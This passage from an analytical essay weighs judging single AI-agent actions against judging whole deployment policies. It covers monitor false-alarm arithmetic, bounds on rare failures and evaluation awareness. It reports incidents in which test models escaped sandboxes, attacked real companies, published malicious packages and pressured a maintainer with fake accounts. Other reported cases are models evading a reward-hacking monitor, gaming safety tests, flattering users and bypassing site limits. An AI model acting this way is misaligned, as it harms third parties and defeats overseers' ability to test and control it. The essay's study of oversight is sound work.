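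Real agents fall somewhere in between, since their answers vary from run to run. But when a caseworker makes a mistake, her supervisor can reasonably start by checking her other files, whereas when the agent makes one, the supervisor has to wonder whether there are mistakes in everyone's files.

### False alarms

Monitors run into trouble with arithmetic when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions:

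| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take one person most of a year, and a reviewer who has just cleared a hundred false alarms in a row may not read the next flag carefully.

Judging single actions is limited because the chance that a flagged action is harmful depends on how common harmful actions are, which no transcript shows. If 1 action in 10 were harmful, the same monitor would be right about 91% of the time when it flagged something. At a different rate of harmful actions, that percentage would change, even if the flagged transcript were word for word the same.

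To make half the flags correct at the original rate of harmful actions, the developers would have to cut wrong flags from 1% to about 0.01% without missing more of the harmful actions. Adding a second check is often easier. If another monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,094 flags, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would leave about 90 true flags and 100 false ones. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents has a second stage that serves the same purpose. But two monitors may well misjudge the same actions, and then the second removes far fewer false alarms.

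DWP's fraud model works in similar conditions. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in December 2025, DWP wrote that over three years it had identified around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff then refused. That is roughly 1 request in 400. Some fraud will have got past the model, so the true rate is probably higher, but fraud is still rare.

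DWP also reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. Such a model can still be wrong about nearly everyone it refers. If 2% of the control sample were fraudulent, for instance, about 6% of the people the model referred would be fraudulent and the other 94% would be honest.

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false alarms, but it can concentrate the remaining ones on fewer people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses census data to show this for a system that flags people who match enough attributes on a list. The most exposed group, Asian and Pacific Islander men, matched 3.68 attributes on average, and the least exposed, Black women, matched 1.49. With a threshold of three matches, the system falsely flagged 69.6% of the first group and 16.9% of the second, a ratio of about four. With a threshold of seven,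 both rates fell, to 7.7% and about 0.1%, but the ratio rose to 107. AI monitors don't generally count attributes like this, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but an engineer who tracks only the total number of false alarms could miss a similar shift.

### What single cases reveal

Still, statistics about thousands of decisions are often poor at explaining any one of them. Galdón-Clavell could measure the gaps in Barcelona but couldn't tell whether they came from the pool of candidates, the platform's filters or the analysts' choices. The agency had kept no record of which keywords the analysts searched for or why they left people out. A few hundred good transcripts might have shown the cause. At the benefits agency, an engineer could infer from a 12% error rate on student claims that something was wrong, but she could learn from the student's transcript that the agent counted a study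 grant as income, which she can fix.

Single-action review is also how people get their money back. An official can reverse the refusal of a claim without waiting for an audit. This matters to a claimant who can't pay this month's rent, because a fairer error rate next year would come too late to help her.

Another great strength of judging individual actions is that it can find errors nobody predicted. An audit measures only the categories somebody thought to record. If the agent refuses people whose surnames contain an apostrophe because a database search fails on that character, a table of results by age or nationality is unlikely to show it, but an appeal from one of those people might. The IMA found no reason for further action on DWP's model, but it still asks people to send in complaints because they help it see where problems are widespread.

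### Grouping actions, and the cost in privacy

Defenders of single-action review can reply that a reviewer can judge actions one at a time and then add up the verdicts. That works quite well for unequal treatment. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates, for each decision, how much a person's protected characteristics, or details that stand in for them, moved the score. On a standard income dataset, these factors raised men's scores by 7.49 points on average and lowered women's by 7.95. The gap of 15.44 points matched the overall disparity between the sexes in direction and relative size. The same estimates can therefore help explain one person's result and reveal a pattern across thousands, although the method has not yet been proven on a live hiring system.

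Grouping a user's requests also helps with harm that builds up across them, since a monitor can then judge them together. Grouping can't change how rare harmful actions are, but several weak signs from one account may justify a closer look when a single sign wouldn't.

Comparing how a model treats different groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. DWP asks claimants optional questions about themselves and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% answer. Too few of the people its model had referred answered, so age, which DWP could work out from dates of birth, was the only legally protected characteristic it could check. Its assessment therefore doesn't show whether the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities fairly. In October 2026 an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026),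 gave no rates and was that DWP doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation".

Collecting more information would close some of these gaps, but the people most at risk of unfair treatment may also have the best reasons not to tell a government department about their health or religion. Raman and colleagues want organisations to gather and disclose much more information about how AI affects different groups, but they accept that disclosing sensitive information can do harm. Linking a user's requests raises a similar problem. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks make it easier to see which requests belong together but reduce access and privacy. An AI company that wants to judge each user's requests as a whole has to keep a record of them, including for the vast majority of users who have done nothing wrong.

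## What does judging the policy as a whole miss?

An agency that judges its deployment policy as a whole can find unequal error rates that a reviewer of single claims would miss. But it usually bases its judgment on tests, averages and written descriptions of its safeguards, which can all look fine while the AI agent seriously harms some claimants.

### Rare failures

Suppose the benefits agency tests its agent on 10,000 randomly chosen old claims, and the agent never makes a mistake that could make someone lose their home. That is encouraging, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails on a fraction p of claims, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n.

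The agency wants the highest value of p that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, that is the value at which a run of n clean tests would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests with no serious failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year, so this test result is still compatible with 300 serious failures a year.

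The real number may well be zero, since 300 is only the highest number the tests leave plausible. But lowering that bound to 3 failures a year would take 1,000,000 tests without a failure, as many tests as the agency has claims. A single failure among the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 470 a year.

The tests also have to be independent. If engineers wrote 200 claims and made 50 versions of each by changing names and amounts, an agent that gets one version right will probably get the other 49 right too. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 200 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.5%, or 15,000 claims a year.

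A pass-or-fail test also discards information about how close an agent came to failing. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to use that information. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a specified bad response, even when that probability is too small for the response to show up in a few attempts. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 claims has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a disastrous decision, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 1,000,000 claims will have about a 1 in 100 chance, and the agency would know this before it had seen any failures.

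Jones and colleagues found the growth regular enough that they could make useful forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. But someone has to specify the bad behaviour in advance, and the test queries have to resemble the real ones.

A model that wanted to avoid detection could also misbehave rarely on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test of this ability, in which models tried to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Two older models succeeded when they had an obvious source of random numbers. Without one, in more realistic conditions, every model's rate fell to zero. Those models therefore seemed to find it hard to act rarely on purpose, although Anthropic couldn't rule out that Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed. Anthropic considers its audits weaker against misbehaviour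 that only a few unusual situations trigger, because the model may be safe in nearly every situation an auditor thinks to try.

### Tests that differ from use

The 3/n bound assumes that the test claims are like the real ones, and an agent that can recognise a test may break that assumption, however many tests it is given. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which can change how it behaves. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a precedent from before AI agents, the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software in the company's cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

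The latest models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release testing in December 2026. In one alignment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of cases, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

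A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96% isn't enough to work out how far to distrust the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used readings of the model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or whether the change made the model look better or worse.

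In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a test that is obviously a test could understate cheating by a factor of nearly five.

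In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Giving it a purpose for the test changed its score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the purpose was right or wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong. For example, a model that mistakes the test for one of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

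The two results may be compatible, because peralice's extra line also told the model what the benchmark measured. If so, evaluators can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. Sometimes they may have to give up on reaching a verdict. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

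Anthropic relies mainly on watching its own staff use a new model for real work. The most concerning behaviour it saw in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during that use, not in its tests. But ordinary work is less varied than a test suite and contains fewer deliberate provocations. Anthropic also tried suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

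Developers can also make a test less informative by training for it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in one test of misbehaviour. The models' scores on that test improved, but their results on separate audits didn't. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which is much less like the test, generalised better.

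To avoid this, Anthropic keeps its audits, its tests of remedies, and its training data separate. When an audit reveals a problem, engineers build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and try remedies against that test. They take the training data for the remedy from another source and never train on the audit.

### Why good results don't simply combine

Even an honest benchmark score is only the first step towards a verdict on a workflow. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a common argument. A model scores well on a benchmark, so a product built from it should do professional work well, human review should improve that work further, and an organisation can therefore authorise its use. The evidence concerns four different things, namely the benchmark answers, the product's outputs, the work after review, and the consequences of using it. Reynolds writes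 Warr(C) for "there is enough evidence for inference C" and puts the problem this way:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even if there is enough evidence for each of two inferences, there may not be enough to make one after the other. The first inference's conclusion has to match the second's starting point in the kind of system, people, conditions, outcome and period. If any of these differ, more evidence is needed to bridge the difference.

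Suppose the agency's agent gets 5% of benchmark claims wrong, and a separate study finds that caseworkers catch 80% of wrong decisions. Multiplying 5% by the 20% they miss gives an estimated final error rate of 1%, or 10,000 claims a year. But the study may have used mistakes by junior staff, which were easy to spot, while the agent's mistakes come with fluent, plausible explanations. If caseworkers catch only 30% of those, the final error rate is 3.5%, or 35,000 claims a year, so the estimate would be far too low even if both studies were sound.

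Reynolds gives a real example from legal research. Companies advertised AI tools as free of hallucinations (made-up or false content) because the tools based their answers on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

The agency could bypass the chain by having its caseworkers and the agent process a few thousand real claims together, then checking the final decisions. The benchmark score would then hardly matter. The results would probably be the better evidence for judging the policy, but they come late, and only the agency can collect them, because the model's developer doesn't see what happens to claimants.

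### Averages that hide people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

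OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and its measure of user approval may have been worse than no measure. A user who is told that their plan to quit their job tomorrow is brave may well press the thumbs-up button, and the harmful conversation then counts as a success. A bigger A/B test would only have measured user approval more precisely. The update also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, along with other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these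 changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The testers' warning was vague, though it is easy to side with them in hindsight. None of them explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch on that evidence depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, a figure OpenAI's account does not include. OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good.

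An average can also mislead because the people at risk are a small share of users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress in a given week. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports those rates and cites Wired's figure of more than 800 million weekly users.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
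|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The same person can appear in more than one row, and OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. Still, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning. If a new model treated all 15 badly and they all complained, overall satisfaction would fall by 0.15 percentage points, too little to notice amid normal variation.

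OpenAI published these estimates when it updated the model to handle distress better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that 65% to 80% fewer responses fell short of its standards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of test responses that met those standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence.

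These are big improvements, but a 91% score means 9% of the responses failed. If 9% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning got a failing response, that would be 108,000 people a week. The true number could be lower, because test conversations are often harder than typical ones, or higher, because a person in distress may send many messages. A failing response may also be unhelpful rather than dangerous. Neither the 91% nor the 108,000 shows how many people came to harm, which can be learned only by looking at particular cases.

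In a later update, OpenAI added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge only over several messages. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. It's good that the safeguard doesn't get in most people's way, but everyday users' preferences can't show whether it works for the few people who need it.

### Safeguards that exist on paper

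A reviewer of a deployment policy often starts from the organisation's description of it, which may be wrong. Anthropic's general practice, for instance, is not to train its models on their reasoning text, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. Penalising a model for writing down a plan to cheat might teach it to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors that read the reasoning would then have no evidence of the plan.

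In its April report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see this reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (rounds of training by trial and reward). The error affected only office tasks, tasks done by operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and math problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made, but thinks it may have made Mythos Preview somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning out of sight. On one test, Mythos Preview completed a secret side task undetected about 3.8% of the time when writing long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models, though nobody has shown that the error caused the increase.

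Anyone who approved the training process based on the written practice would have approved something Anthropic wasn't doing. A random sample of 50 training episodes would have had a 98% chance of including at least one affected episode (1 − 0.92^50). But the reviewer would also have had to check what the reward code received, because the transcript alone might look normal. Jurkovic and colleagues could not have made such a check on the August risk report, because they worked only from its text. The gap in the biology classifiers was a similar failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports another, in which a misconfiguration connected supposedly offline tests to the internet.

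Testing how well a safeguard works is different from checking that it is switched on. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the caught examples repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of them below the threshold for a severe issue. These results help in judging the monitor's design, but they don't show that it was running on every episode.

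### What only whole-policy review can do

Despite these gaps, some decisions have to be made before there is any real action to judge. The agency can cap awards and set up an appeal before the agent handles its first claim. If the agency waited until the agent made a bad refusal, an official could reverse it, but a family that had already lost its home might not get it back.

Whole-policy review can also leave room for error. As Apollo Research (2026) explains, the EU's code of practice requires developers to include safety margins when deciding how much risk is acceptable, to allow for limitations and uncertainty in their assessments. Suppose the agency will tolerate at most 300 serious failures a year. Then 10,000 clean tests are just enough, with no margin in case the agent behaves differently in tests or new kinds of claims arrive. For a bound three times lower, the agency needs 30,000.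 A reviewer of single claims can't set such a margin, because it concerns claims that nobody has made yet.

Whether a policy is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. Say the agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims and takes a day, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 3% and take six weeks. An official who read all 20,000 of the agent's wrong refusals would have good reason to be appalled, but would not learn from them that caseworkers would have made 30,000. A third policy, in which the agent grants claims alone and sends every proposed refusal to a caseworker, might beat both. If the agent proposed 200,000 refusals a year, including the 20,000 wrong ones, and caseworkers caught half of the mistakes, only 10,000 wrong refusals would remain. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 33,000 hours a year, and the agency could decide whether that was worth paying for.

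Comparing whole policies also matters when a better model becomes available. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far, because people give a more capable model harder work with less supervision. The company compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. If the agency bought an agent that made half as many mistakes per claim, then let it decide five times as many claims, it would make two and a half times as many mistakes in total.

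## What can one bad action show about the whole policy?

If the benefits agency finds one disastrous decision among a million, it still knows very little about how often such decisions happen. The true rate could be much lower or much higher than the obvious estimate of one in a million, because a policy with either rate could produce exactly one disaster by chance.

Suppose the policy produces λ disasters per million decisions on average. If they are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none in a million is e^(−λ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ). By convention, the lowest plausible λ is the value at which one or more disasters would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the highest is the value at which one or none would:

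1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.03

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.6

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million. Even if there had been no disasters, a rate of up to 3 per million would have been plausible under the 3/n bound. The agency can't use the count alone to decide whether to withdraw its agent, so it has to find out why the disaster happened. AI developers had to do the same in 2026, after models being tested broke into real organisations' computers.

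### The July disclosures

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* adds that one agent broke into another outside system because that system held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

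Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents across six runs. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a mock computer system and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment had left a connection open.

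Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, identified the company as real, and stopped.

Anthropic thought the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task.) On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked while acting on a false premise it had given them. The company was also somewhat reassured that only the newest of the three models stopped, though it warned that three isolated incidents weren't a controlled comparison.

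### How the first reading changed

On August 4, AISI reported similar behaviour in its own tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, the institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused.

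AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain this incident. That also made it less convincing to explain the July incidents as operational errors.

Ten days later, Anthropic published its August risk report, which raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the recent incidents behind the rise were the cybersecurity ones. A handful of test runs thus changed a rating that covers all the company's models. Anthropic hadn't yet measured how often its models misbehave, so the new rating doesn't represent a measured increase in that rate. But the incidents were a good reason to be less sure of the old rating, because the audits Anthropic runs before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

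On August 31, Anthropic described the July incidents as a failure of operational security together with two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic was blunter about the original mistake, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

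### Replaying a transcript

Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which an engineer cuts off a transcript partway through, edits one detail, lets the model continue from there many times, and counts how often it still takes the harmful action. If the count changes, that detail probably matters to the behaviour.

| Model | Detail changed | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the target was real | The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted in about 45% |
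| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It never used the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the target in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, nearly always just reading |
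| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | It never acted |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation, signs of a real target should have reduced the attacks. Those signs changed what the model wrote much more than what it did, until the evidence was conclusive. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Someone who saw only the two outcomes might have proposed the same remedy for both models, but the replays suggest that Opus 4.7 mainly needed clear limits on what it was allowed to touch.

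Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the system was real at only 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it very differently in the middle of the task.

The replays also made the good news from July less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped attacking and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed down in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in others, but its original decision to stop was a poor guide to what it would usually do.

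Replays have their own weaknesses. The model starts from a transcript in which it has already behaved badly, and may simply continue that behavior. In longer replays, another Claude model has to invent the outside world's responses. Results from one transcript also may not hold for another. For instance, the newer Opus 5 always held back at the key step in Mythos 5's transcript, but almost never did in the research model's transcript.

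### From one transcript to a rate

A replay can show how often a model misbehaves in a particular situation. To estimate how often the misbehaviour will happen in use, one also needs to know how often the situation comes up:

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(harm given the situation)

For the second factor, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models through them from the beginning. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If each model had 150 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 75% to 87% for Mythos 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models' improvement on Mythos 5 is far too large to be luck, but the difference between them could easily be noise. The older Opus 4.7 had a lower rate than all three, at 22%.

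These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that did severe harm also correctly claimed that at least part of the scene was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

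Estimating the first factor means searching logs, and the July search missed transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering files for METR's independent investigation. They included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

Anthropic then widened the search beyond the hacking tests to about 481 million transcripts, including material from tests, training and subagents (agents that work for another agent). A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It wasn't a search of customers' everyday conversations.

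The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference:

| What someone counts | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search | 7 of about 481 million | About 1 in 69 million |
| Tests in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Simulated exercises with Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | 82% |

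The AISI figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is based on only 43 runs, so its 95% interval is wide, at about 10% to 36%. The rows cover different models and don't all use the same threshold for harm, but most of the gap between the top and bottom rows probably comes from how often the models had an opportunity to do harm. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model never had the chance to attack a real system, while the simulated exercises were designed to tempt it.

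Suppose one of the benefits agency's claimants loses her home because the records database was down and the agent treated her missing record as grounds for refusal. The logs show the database was down for 10 of the year's million claims. Engineers replay her transcript 150 times, and the agent makes the same refusal in 45 of the replays, or 30%. The agency should then expect about three such refusals a year (10 × 0.3). Allowing for chance in the replays, the range is about 2.3 to 3.8, which is much narrower than 0.03 to 5.6. But this estimate covers only this cause and assumes that the replays resemble real claims.

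### Set-up, written policy or model

Knowing the rate of bad actions isn't enough to decide what to change. Anthropic found causes in the test set-up, in its rules for running the tests and in the models.

The set-up faults included the open connection and targets that the models couldn't reach. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. In replays, when Anthropic gave the research model a permitted way to give up on a broken task, the model always used it within four turns of its target going down. Even a model that tends to act recklessly may do no damage if it has an acceptable way to stop.

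Other faults were in the rules and standard practices. The prompts stated that there was no internet access but did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection and generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended. These were problems with the practices more than with how staff carried them out, since staff could have followed them exactly and still missed an attack. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, check that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen.

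An inquiry into faults in a few test runs of Mythos 5 led back to a product decision that affected everyone who used the model. Anthropic had trained two versions, only one of which was trained on a few exercises that reward accepting failure when a task is impossible. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks removing those exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

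Anthropic used the OpenAI incident to run a similar test of whether training was a cause. It built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried out the attack. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

The incidents were weaker evidence against the public deployments than against Anthropic's internal one. The tests ran without the cybersecurity classifiers that protect the public models, and Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. But one transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident, exposed a weakness in a safeguard used across the company, the monitor for Anthropic's own agents described in the August risk report. The monitor would probably have missed the incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.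 It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could see that reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic hid it.

### Actions on real websites

In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases from tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

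Anthropic called the impact minimal and considered the actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins. But working around an obstacle instead of stopping looks like a milder form of the same recklessness, which makes it harder to treat that tendency as specific to hacking exercises. The actions still don't show that Claude would attack a company during office work.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the dangerous situation much rarer without changing how the model behaves in it. The remedy is sensible while the cause is uncertain, but it can make tests less realistic and doesn't help customers whose agents need the web.

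### Is one incident just an anecdote?

We can't use the six runs or the 82% to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Hacking tests reward persistence, developers run them many thousands of times, and anyone who searches hundreds of millions of transcripts should expect to find something alarming. A sceptic who objects on these grounds that all this makes too much of a few strange runs is right about that estimate.

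But an organisation's case for its policy also includes claims that a single event can refute. The claim "Our tests have no internet connection" was false, however rarely a model used the connection. If the benefits agency's safety case includes the claim that no one will ever lose their home because of a wrong refusal, one such eviction refutes that claim.

Other researchers also found the behaviour seen in these incidents when they rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning says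 that it is in a simulation. That seems right for these cases, because the model's reasons for believing it was in a simulation were often invalid, although a model that correctly spots a crude fake deserves less suspicion.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the July incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic knew of no such incidents until it began its search on July 23, though the earliest had happened in January.

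## What happened in fields that judge both?

In 2026 Anthropic had to work out what a few bad test runs showed about all its models. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) faced much the same problem in October 2023, when it took a whole fleet of driverless taxis off the road three weeks after one crash. Social media platforms, benefits agencies and police forces have faced versions of it too.

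### Driverless cars

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

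The DMV used this one manoeuvre to draw a conclusion about every car Cruise ran. It wrote that the vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a crash involves a pedestrian. One manoeuvre is thin statistical evidence for that. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. Their paper *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) notes that robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each at the time. That was too little driving for anyone to compare rates of the worst crashes.

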